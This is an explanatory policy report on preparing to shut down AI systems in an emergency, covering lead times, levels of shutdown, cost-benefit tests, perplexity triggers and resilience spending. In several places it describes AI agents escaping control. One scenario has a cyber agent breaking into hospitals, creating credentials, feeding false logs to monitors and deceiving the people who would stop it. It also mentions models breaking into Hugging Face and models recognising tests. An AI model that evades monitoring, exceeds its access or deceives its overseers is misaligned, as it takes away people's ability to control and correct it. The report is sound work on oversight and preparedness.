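# Preparing to shut down AI systems in an emergency before the danger is high

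## Shutdown capability and the question of when to build it

A shutdown capability lets a company or government stop an AI system quickly. It consists of technical controls that halt the system, staff who have practised using them, and legal authority for whoever gives the order. AI companies already have part of this because they run many of their systems themselves and can turn them off. Governments have much less. During 2026, legislators, companies and researchers argued about whether to build the rest while the systems in use still pose little danger, build it later, or never build it.

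To stop an AI system within hours, officials would need to prepare beforehand. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, list what someone would have to find out: where the incident comes from, which intervention would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention and how to reach them, and how to check that it had worked. An organisation that takes up these questions only once an emergency begins will spend its few hours working out the answers, including whom to contact.

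In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) asked whether US authorities could stop an escaped AI system by cutting its electricity, and concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do so both quickly and legally. Officials might also fail to find the right machines, and on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. Cutting power is the crudest way to stop a system, and gentler methods might still work, but they mostly depend on a private firm that is both willing and able to act.

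### Three parts, three lead times

The lead time of a shutdown capability is the time from the decision to build it until it works. The warning time is the time between a clear sign of danger and the emergency. People can wait for the sign before they start building only if the lead time is shorter than the warning time, because otherwise the capability will not be ready when the emergency comes.

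Some of the technical controls are already products. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, has one that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Others are unfinished. At OpenAI, as of September 2026, automated alerts go to researchers and security engineers, who have 30 minutes to verify them, and the company's stated end goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases, according to Alex Goryachev (2026). A shutdown control also does no good if nobody knows it is needed. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks over ten trials. Axios reports that half of the attacks went undetected in all ten trials, and that the monitors caught only eight every time. Engineers can probably build a shutdown control faster than they can build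 reliable monitoring. If so, the technical lead time depends on how long the monitoring takes to build.

Staff can be appointed more quickly, but they are harder to keep ready. Meeting a 30-minute window requires someone on call who can read the alert, knows what a shutdown will break, and will not spend most of that time looking for a superior. People learn this by rehearsing and lose it as colleagues leave and systems change. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) therefore advises AI developers to hold regular training exercises and calls for well-defined escalation protocols.

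Legal authority has the least predictable lead time. A legislature might pass a shutdown law within weeks of a disaster, or never. Two members of the US House introduced a bill in July 2026, and a senator blocked a related one in September. Meanwhile, officials rely on existing laws. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off two Anthropic models. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), no coherent framework governed when or by what standard it should do so.

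The parts also depend on one another. Staff cannot drill with a shutdown control until engineers have built it, and engineers cannot build to a legal standard until someone has written it. Work done in parallel takes only as long as its slowest part, but when each team has to wait for the one before it, the lead times add up.

### How a frontier model runs

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer trains it on a very large number of specialised chips, and training produces a set of learned numbers called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Running a trained model to produce answers or actions is called inference.

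Inference takes place in data centres, where chips hold the weights in memory and process requests from many customers at once. Some customers type into a chat window. Others are businesses that connect their software to the model and pay by the token, which is a word or a piece of one. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model with looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, for organisations that Anthropic has approved. Anyone ordering the withdrawal of "Fable" would therefore have to specify whether the order also covered Mythos. Cloud companies also rent out the machines, which complicates a shutdown further because the model's developer, the hardware's owner and the customer may be three different firms.

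An agent is a model with tools. A program gives the model a goal, carries out the step the model proposes (such as a search, a command or a payment), returns the result to the model, and repeats. To do this, the agent needs credentials, the passwords and keys that give access to other systems. A delay of hours in shutting down matters because an agent, unlike a chatbot, keeps acting after its user has left, until it finishes or someone stops it.

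### Stopping a user, a model, a data centre or a whole industry

"Kill switch", the term most politicians use, covers shutdowns of very different sizes. In the smallest, the company revokes credentials to end one customer's access or one agent's session, without interrupting other users. *AI Kill Switches Won't Solve the Rogue AI Problem* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) points out that AI companies can already build tools for this. A shutdown this small may be enough in many incidents.

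Withdrawing a whole model is a bigger step, since every customer loses it at once. It also works only on copies that the developer controls. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a closed model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented machines. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or the hardware it runs on. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model at all once it has published the weights.

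A data centre's operator has to carry out a shutdown, which also cuts off customers unrelated to the target. The sites that can train a frontier model are few enough to watch, or nearly so. Running one takes far less computing power, so the sites that could do it are more numerous, smaller and less visible.

Stopping all AI development is different from shutting down AI systems in an emergency. Rival companies and states would have to agree to it or be forced to, and because it is aimed mainly at training, it would not by itself shut down existing models. People can want a shutdown capability without wanting to stop development. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican sponsor of the House bill, said when he introduced it that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should".

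### The emergency in view

Most of these proposals address loss of control, which Somani and colleagues define as a situation in which human oversight no longer constrains an AI system, with possibly catastrophic results. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared the definitions in use and found no consensus. For example, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models allows that people might regain control, while the International AI Safety Report uses the term only when there is no clear way to regain it.

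Stix and colleagues propose three degrees instead. Deviation causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, up to human extinction. A shutdown capability is most useful for bounded loss of control. Ordinary controls can deal with a deviation, and strict loss of control is by definition permanent, so a shutdown would come too late. Colgan and colleagues take a different approach but reach a similar conclusion, that officials would most want a power shutdown when a moderately dangerous system is running on identifiable hardware.

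A trigger is an event or measurement, fixed in advance, that starts a preparation or an emergency action. In 2025, Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response. Without one, responders would spend the first hours arguing about whether the emergency has begun.

### How low is the present danger?

The proposal to prepare early assumes that today's systems are not yet very dangerous. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) sets out the grounds for this assumption in unusual detail. It covers the models the company had deployed as of summer 2025 and considers the risk of misalignment, in which models act on aims their developers did not intend. It puts the risk that such actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible".

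By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low". Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the company disclosed incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the "low" rating by arguing that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the misalignment the company knows about does little expected harm, and that severe and pervasive misalignment it has failed to notice is very unlikely. If such misalignment does exist, the report considers safeguards "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe, which offers limited reassurance. The company also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken much of the evidence.

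Anthropic is also assessing its own products, and outside readers have agreed only in part. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively accepted in November that misalignment risk was still low, but rejected Anthropic's decision that its newest model had not crossed a separate threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research. The testing organisation METR had reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, from February 2026, and found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. The dispute over research speed matters here because faster research would shorten the warning time, even if no present model is dangerous.

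Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, sees little risk from current AI models but serious danger within a decade. In September 2026, after his colleague Jacob Coxon had resigned in alarm, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported. He added that "the risk from present models is low". Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quoted him more fully, showing that his worry was superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves. His two statements are consistent only if most of the danger comes later, because 10% spread evenly over ten years is slightly more than 1% a year, and few people would call that chance of extinction low. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement that nobody can check.

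Two months later the premise looked weaker. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to describe debates inside the two companies. According to them, many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and internal tests have found those models difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts the company.

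The sources are anonymous, "many" doesn't specify a proportion, and a model can be unfit for release without being close to causing a catastrophe. Still, an Anthropic spokesperson conceded to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the most serious known escape of 2026 was by unreleased models. A shutdown capability that covered only public services would miss the systems that worry these employees most. Nor can anyone now take for granted that the present danger is low. It is low compared with what the same people expect later, and any decision about when to build the capability has to start from that comparison.

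### Four answers

Some people want to build shutdown capability now. In his office's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), Ted Lieu, the Democratic sponsor of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), called it "imperative" that AI systems have a kill switch and that the federal government have "clear authority and process" to use it. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works with officials on emergency preparedness, argues that "reporting is not response": three jurisdictions require companies to report AI incidents, but no federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous threshold.

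Others would prepare in stages, starting with plans and modest controls and adding stronger measures as signs of danger grow. Somani and colleagues propose that governments and developers agree on what counts as loss of control and how to detect it, and that developers write and rehearse escalation protocols. Stix and colleagues would start from where a system is deployed, what it can reach and what it has permission to do, then add emergency plans that are easy to carry out.

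A third camp opposes giving governments the power to shut down AI systems. Senator Rand Paul blocked the Senate bill on 16 September 2026, arguing that Congress could kill innovation if it rushed to act before anyone understood the technology (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI 'kill switch' bill killed by Rand Paul*). The Center for Data Innovation objects that a government-directed switch would attract hackers and make foreign customers doubt that American AI will stay on. It adds that companies can already intervene in their own systems. According to Hale (2026, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*), the British government also rejected calls for a kill switch in September.

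The last answer is to spend on resilience, so that a rogue system can do less damage. The Center for Data Innovation comes close to this answer when it observes that OpenAI still had to revoke credentials and rebuild compromised infrastructure after the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that a shutdown switch would not have spared it that work. On this view, stronger defences help whether the attacker is an escaped agent, a criminal with an open-weight model or an unidentified system, while a switch helps only against a system that somebody can find and turn off.

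## Economic arguments for building early and for waiting

People who want to build a shutdown capability now and people who want to wait often agree that an emergency is possible, but disagree about whether there will be time to prepare once the danger is clear. Suppose the capability takes two years to build. If a clear sign of danger comes three years before the emergency, a government can wait for the sign, start work and finish with a year to spare. Waiting saves the upkeep without losing any protection. If the sign comes only six months before the emergency, the capability will be ready eighteen months too late.

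In practice, building starts only when somebody decides to act, which may be long after the warning sign appears. A government that takes a year to agree on what it has seen has one less year to build, and governments have political reasons to put off this kind of spending.

Lead times also vary widely. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rates 35 measures for restricting dangerous AI work by how ready the technology is. It finds no technological hurdle for 15 of them, such as tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centres. Twelve need significant effort, and eight, including chips that verify their own location, lack even working prototypes. The ratings are preliminary and ignore politics, and most of the measures are meant for halting AI development, not for stopping a system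 within hours. Still, inspectors could start work soon after a legislature authorised them, while a chip not yet designed will probably take years to reach enough data centres to matter.

Delay can lengthen the lead time. Barnett and colleagues want international tracking of AI hardware to begin soon because they say tracking will only get harder, and they cite a forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. Anyone who plans to wait for a warning sign should therefore use the lead time they expect when the sign appears, which may be longer than today's.

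### A test, with invented numbers

Building early helps only if the warning is shorter than the lead time. The shutdown also has to work, and it has to avert a loss. A government that accepts this reasoning should build now if

h × P(warning < lead) × q × D > yearly cost + expected harm from wrongful use

Here h is the chance of an emergency in a given year, and P(warning < lead) is the chance that the warning time is shorter than the time needed to build the shutdown capability. The chance that a shutdown works is q, which depends largely on whether operators can find every copy of the system and turn it off. D is the loss that a successful shutdown averts. The yearly cost is upkeep, including the drills that maintain readiness. Wrongful use covers any shutdown that should not have happened, whether because officials misread the evidence, abused their power or let an attacker gain access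 to the controls.

The following numbers are invented and only show how the test works. Let h be 0.5%, P(warning < lead) 0.6, q 0.5 and D $1 trillion. The expected benefit is then $1.5 billion a year. Against it stand $300 million of upkeep and a 2% yearly chance of a wrongful shutdown that does $20 billion of harm, which adds $400 million. The benefit is about twice the total cost of $700 million, so the government should build. Changing a single number can reverse the answer:

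| Change to the example | Benefit per year | Cost per year | Build now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.5 billion | $700 million | Yes |
| Shutdown works 10% of the time | $300 million | $700 million | No |
| Yearly chance of an emergency is 0.1% | $300 million | $700 million | No |
| Warning is too short in only 20% of cases | $500 million | $700 million | No |
| Yearly chance of a wrongful shutdown is 10% | $1.5 billion | $2.3 billion | No |

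With everything else fixed, the two sides are equal when q is about 23%, or when h is about 0.23%.

Harm from wrongful shutdowns should count against building a shutdown capability only to the extent that the capability would add to it. Officials can order shutdowns without a purpose-built capability, as the Commerce Department did in June. If clear rules and practised staff made such orders more careful, building the capability would reduce this harm, which would count in favour of building it.

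### How far to trust the arithmetic

The least certain number is h. No AI system has yet caused an emergency on this scale, so h can't be estimated from past cases, and the companies that know the systems best describe the risk in words such as "low". The test can't determine which estimate of h is right, but its result depends on the choice. A reader who used Evan Hubinger's extinction estimate of roughly 1% a year would build, while one who thought that rate ten times too high would wait, because 0.1% is below the break-even point.

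Multiplying the averages also overstates the benefit if shutdowns are more likely to fail in the worst emergencies, as they probably are. A highly capable system that has copied itself widely is more dangerous and harder to turn off than a less capable agent on a known machine. Suppose half of all emergencies are mild, with $100 billion at stake and a 90% chance that a shutdown works, and half are severe, with $1.9 trillion at stake and a 10% chance. The average amount at stake is still $1 trillion, and the average chance of success is still 50%. But a shutdown capability would save an average of $140 billion per emergency instead of $500 billion, and its yearly benefit would drop from $1.5 billion to $420 million, which is less than it costs.

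Including human extinction shifts the calculation the other way. Anyone who sets D high enough can justify almost any spending, even if the emergency is unlikely and a shutdown would probably fail. An opponent can make the harm from wrongful use just as large by imagining a government that uses its control over AI to entrench itself permanently. Once both sides have entered enormous numbers, the result only reflects what each already believed. The calculation is more useful for bounded emergencies, where people can at least argue about the figures, and for finding out which figure a disagreement depends on.

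### The case for waiting

A capability can pass the test and still not be worth buying this year. In real-options theory, a branch of investment economics, the right to invest later has value, just as an option to buy a share has value before anyone uses it. This right is worth most when the investor cannot recover the money, does not know what the investment will be worth and expects to find out soon.

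The test above left out the one-off cost of construction, which affects whether to build now or wait. Suppose officials think h is either 0.9% or 0.1%, with even odds, and will know which in a year. Building takes a year. If h is 0.9%, the capability is worth $2 billion a year after upkeep and wrongful use. If h is 0.1%, it loses money every year and the officials will scrap it. Starting now gains them an extra year of protection if h is 0.9%, but wastes the whole construction cost if h is 0.1%. Ignoring interest, they should start now if construction costs less than $2 billion and wait if it costs more.

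The argument for waiting depends on learning something during the wait, and officials would learn almost nothing from a year without an emergency. Suppose they start out thinking the annual chance of an emergency is equally likely to be 0.9% or 0.1%. The chance of a year without an emergency is 99.1% in the first case and 99.9% in the second, so after such a year they would still think the higher figure 49.8% likely. They would need better evidence, such as reports of near misses or tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and somebody has to pay to collect it. The argument also applies less to inexpensive parts of a shutdown capability, such as a contact list or a draft law, because delaying them saves little.

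A second reason to wait is that controls built early may become obsolete. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) observed that the United States, the European Union, Britain and China were preparing laws on the assumption that AI would advance through larger-scale pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies were by then turning to "reasoning" models, which instead use more computing power at inference, when the model is run. Officials who had based their controls on the size of training runs would not have been monitoring the stage where the use of computing power was growing.

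The trend then reversed again. OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but has improved sharply since GPT-5.3, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A government that had rewritten its rules in 2025 to ignore pretraining would have been wrong a second time. This is a good reason not to write a training method into law, but a weaker reason to delay other preparations, because a company will need someone who can revoke an agent's credentials at any hour, however it trained the model.

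In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a young technology but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. This dilemma gives people a reason to wait, since a shutdown capability designed today may address the wrong danger, and a reason to build early, since adding one later may be slow and expensive. Barnett and colleagues warn that regulating dangerous AI after its release "will require much more invasive measures, and may not be possible at all".

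The "Last-minute Wake-up" plan outlines what a government that waited too long would have to do. In it, world leaders act only after AI has become very advanced and has done substantial harm. They first deal with the acute emergency and then impose worldwide monitoring of AI chips. If the technology for verifying what chips are doing is mature, they can let some approved work continue. If it isn't, they may have to shut the chips off completely. Waiting may therefore save money now but leave the government with the least selective and most expensive form of shutdown.

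### Preparing in stages

Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct, and staged preparation follows that advice. A government starts with cheap, reversible steps and decides in advance which events will trigger the expensive ones. The early steps matter mainly because they shorten the lead time. If lawyers have drafted the order, engineers have a tested design and the responsible staff are already in post, a two-year job might take only six months, and eight months' warning would be enough.

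Companies and regulators already use triggers for their safeguards. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe policies in which a developer commits to specific safety measures if its models cross set thresholds of dangerous capability. A voluntary Chinese framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025, has "yellow lines" that call for more protection and oversight, and "red lines" that can stop further development or release. Under the European Union's code of practice, developers should define tiers of risk, including at least one beyond what current models can do, and estimate when models might reach it. A government needs that estimate to start building early enough to finish before the danger arrives.

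These policies do not themselves provide a way to shut down AI systems. Zhang and colleagues say they care more about fire-resistant building codes than about fire escapes, and a shutdown capability is closer to a fire escape. A company could comply fully with its threshold policy while the government still had no practised way to respond if the safeguards failed.

A trigger for building must also go off earlier than a trigger for shutting down, by the whole lead time plus however long officials need to check the evidence and agree on it. It can be less reliable, because a false alarm that starts a construction project wastes part of a budget, while one that stops a model could, in the invented example, do $20 billion of damage. Officials can therefore start building on fairly weak evidence, but should require much stronger evidence before shutting a model down.

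### Perplexity as a trigger

In November 2026 OpenAI put forward a possible trigger, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word or part of a word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures and proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they had become better, by some concrete standard, at understanding and monitoring their models.

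Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. In an earlier essay with Ilya Sutskever, *Governance of superintelligence*, they had written that stopping superintelligence "would require something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. They now propose a much less demanding measure, an agreement among the leading companies to hold back at certain points. But as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

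Their limits would apply to developing new models, not to shutting down running ones. But a government could use the same figures to decide when to start building a shutdown capability, and OpenAI's record gives an idea of how well that would have worked. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast, from February 2026.

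If a government had chosen a danger level 0.1 below the latest model at the end of 2025, it would have expected about four and a half years of warning at the old rate, but at the new rate it would have had less than eight months. A two-year construction project scheduled then would have seemed early but finished far too late. Some of the change in rate may come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Even so, anyone who sets a trigger by extending a past trend should leave a wide margin.

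On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but found three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. One is that loss misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), gives Kaplan's figures. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but scored 137 on a combined measure of capability, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

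Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily game the measure. A developer could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they would have more trouble with a company that changed how it splits text into pieces or trained its model to predict several words at once, because the company might have honest reasons for either change.

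The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes Kaplan's further point that companies could spend the pause finding better ways to train. Larsen and colleagues share this worry. A company that kept such methods in reserve could advance very quickly once the limit loosened or it broke the agreement. People preparing a shutdown would then have very little warning after a long quiet period.

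Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as a first standard that companies could improve over time, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. Their case is stronger for a trigger that only starts preparation, because a company has much less motive to game a measure that leads a government to hire staff than one that halts the company's own training. The measure would still miss reinforcement learning, even if no company gamed it. Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. A government could start building as soon as any one of these measures crossed its threshold. This would cause more false alarms, but they would do little harm at this stage.

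### Spending on resilience instead

Money for a shutdown capability could instead go to defences that work without one. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for a broad portfolio of defences and call resilience "the most neglected component today". They published the piece in November while launching a non-profit research organisation to study such questions, so they have a stake in the answer. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on what the models can do. Narayanan and Kapoor set out the basis for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that likens AI to electricity and the internet.

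If they are right about the pace, many dangers will come with long warnings, which makes waiting more attractive. This argument is weaker for an escaped agent. Hospitals and banks may take years to adopt a new technology, but an agent that already has the passwords to their systems does not have to wait for them to adopt it.

The claim of neglect is open to question, because the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience (Woollaston, 2026, *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*). But the commitment does not show that working defences are in place. In December, *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) still found that American critical infrastructure was adopting AI faster than anyone could guard against the risks.

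In the invented example, a resilience programme that halved the loss from every emergency would be worth $2.5 billion a year, more than the shutdown capability. It would help even when the warning was short or nobody could find the system to turn it off. It would also limit the damage from criminals and ordinary failures, a benefit the example does not count. But preparing hospitals, power companies and banks could cost far more than the $300 million a year assumed for a shutdown capability, and those defences would also take time to put in place.

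The two kinds of spending also affect each other. If resilience halves the losses in an emergency, the benefit of the shutdown capability falls to $750 million a year, barely above its cost of $700 million. But an economy that copes better with an attack would probably also cope better with losing a model it relies on. If resilience also halves the harm from a wrongful shutdown, the cost falls to $500 million and the capability is again clearly worth having, though by a smaller margin than before. Officials who know that hospitals can manage for a week without a model can also order a shutdown sooner, on weaker evidence.

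## Engineering studies of what can be switched off

In the invented example, a shutdown capability stopped being worthwhile when the chance that a shutdown works fell from 50% to 10%. That chance depends heavily on where somebody intervenes. Feldgoise and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, distinguish several levels, from the chips and buildings that run an AI system to the software and networks through which it acts. The firm with technical control of the switch at a given level may have had no part in developing the AI. Each level also has narrow and broad switches. A network operator can block one internet address or many, and a data-centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

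In a study published by Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab in October 2026, Colgan and colleagues arrange the responses in six escalating steps. The first is detection. Next, the developer or cloud provider voluntarily disconnects the agent, the developer shuts down the model, or the data-centre operator shuts down the site. If all that fails, authorities could compel firms to cut the site's network connections and, as a last resort, its electricity, which is the least precise and most expensive step. The table below leaves out detection and adds controls inside the chip. The speeds are rough and assume that somebody has already found the system and decided to stop it.

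| Level | Who holds the switch | Speed | What else stops | Needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account or agent | Developer or cloud provider | Minutes | One customer's work | A full list of credentials |
| Model | Developer | Minutes to hours | Every customer's use of the model | A rehearsed way to withdraw it everywhere |
| Data centre | Site operator | Minutes to hours | Other customers at the site | Staff on call and a map of the machines |
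| Network | Many telecoms and hosting firms | Hours or days | Other traffic on the same links | A list of every connection and power to compel each firm |
| Electricity | Utility or grid operator | Days or more if a court must order it | The whole site, perhaps its neighbours | A legal procedure and a way to stop backup power |
| Chip | Whoever issues the chip's licence | As long as the current licence lasts | All work on those chips | New chips with secure controls |

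### Accounts, models and data centres

A company whose model a criminal is misusing can block the criminal's internet address, restrict the account or disable the program that gives the model its tools, with little effect on other customers. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge is harder to stop because it may hold credentials that no human knows about. Agents have already acquired and used such credentials, according to Colgan and colleagues. An operator can revoke only the credentials on its list, so somebody has to keep that list complete. MuleSoft says its product blocks any credentials an agent needs, even if the agent tries to evade an order to stop, but Axios cites no outside test of this claim.

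OpenAI has changed its procedure for alerts that its staff are unsure about. According to Axios, responders must now pause the agent's activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before its models broke into Hugging Face, which would have left ample time for the procedure. But this is an easy test, because OpenAI overhauled its response system after that incident and the designers had already studied the attack.

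Withdrawing a model stops only the copies that its developer hosts, so data centre operators have to stop any others. Barnett and colleagues think this is relatively straightforward technically as long as the AI has not spread beyond data centres. They see no technological obstacle to installing controls there, such as kill switches for chips and limits on the connections between machines.

The operator may still be unwilling, unreachable or compromised. It may also not know which machines to turn off, because a large AI system runs on many at once and other customers' machines may be in the same building. Without an up-to-date map, the operator has to choose between missing part of the system and cutting off other customers too.

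Disconnecting the site from the internet stops an agent from reaching hospitals or copying itself elsewhere, even if its machines stay on. Staff can do this quickly if the operator cooperates. Otherwise officials have to contact every firm that carries the site's traffic, because one missed connection may be enough for the agent to reach other systems. Colgan and colleagues consider the legal authority to order a disconnection ill-suited, untested or both.

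### Why officials could not simply cut the power

Colgan and colleagues chose a scenario in which people would still obey the law, reasoning that officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles in a threat to civilisation. In their example, the mid-sized firm's adapted cyber agent breaks into a few hundred organisations over several weeks, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what it can reach. It also extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the defenders can respond. The firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong because the agent supplies it with false logs.

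Cutting the power becomes relevant only when gentler responses have failed. The developer may be unwilling or unable to act, the system may have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it, or the people involved may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could cause all of these failures by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people who would otherwise order a shutdown. The failures are therefore more likely to happen together than they would be if they were independent.

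Heatmap News' *Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that officials could not lawfully cut the power fast enough because grid rules do not provide for disconnecting an industrial site at a moment's notice. The rules also do not anticipate a computing facility that could suddenly endanger people thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually get a court order, but by then the AI agent might have copied itself to another site. Colgan and colleagues nevertheless regard the courts as the realistic route if private firms refuse to act. They add that current policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision.

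The finding matters less if the firms cooperate. The managers in the scenario would have strong reasons to stop an agent that was robbing hospitals in their firm's name, and they could ask the data centre to turn off their machines. But convincing them might take days, because their logs would show nothing unusual. In this case, monitoring that the agent could not falsify would probably help more than a new power over utilities.

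Colgan and colleagues identify five ways a lawful order to shut down an AI agent could fail. For example, officials might be unable to locate the agent's hardware, legal and institutional uncertainties might delay the people who have to act, or the site might have its own backup power.

Backup power can keep data centres running without the grid, as events in Northern Virginia show. In the summer of 2024, 60 of the region's more than 200 data centres dropped off the grid and switched to on-site generators, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Big Tech's data center boom poses new risk to US grid operators* (2025). A standard safety mechanism that protects chips from voltage swings triggered the change. Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES* puts the lost demand at 1.5 gigawatts and describes a longer interruption a year later, when a fire knocked out a substation and the data centres it served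 used backup power for several days.

Demand fell by much more on 22 July 2026. Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, reports that data centres drawing 3.8 gigawatts tripped offline, the largest such event in the history of PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and neighbouring states. The sites briefly switched to their generators after a fault on a power line in Ashburn, according to a Russian report, ServerNews' *Сбой в «Аллее дата-центров» привёл к мгновенному отключению 3 ГВт мощностей* (2026).

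Nobody was trying to stop these data centres, so the events don't show how long one would last if officials also blocked its fuel deliveries. But several days is a long time for an agent that might need only hours to move. Somebody could go to the site and turn off the generators, but an operator who allowed that would presumably have agreed to turn off the computers.

A sudden loss of demand can also threaten the power supply of nearby customers. After one such loss in 2024, PJM and the local utility had to reduce output from power plants. Quartz (2026), citing an incident report from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), describes a scramble to prevent widespread blackouts. Disconnecting one medium-sized site would probably be manageable, especially if grid operators had notice. But if nobody knew which building held the agent and officials disconnected a whole cluster,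 they could cut power to the hospitals they were trying to protect.

Some new sites will hardly depend on the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that 12 planned projects, with about 10.6 gigawatts of capacity, would rely mainly on their own power supply. A much smaller off-grid site in Virginia ran on backup diesel generators when its gas turbines failed for 24 hours. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* notes that controls on energy suit large, concentrated and visible sites that need permits. A small site with its own generators meets few of those conditions.

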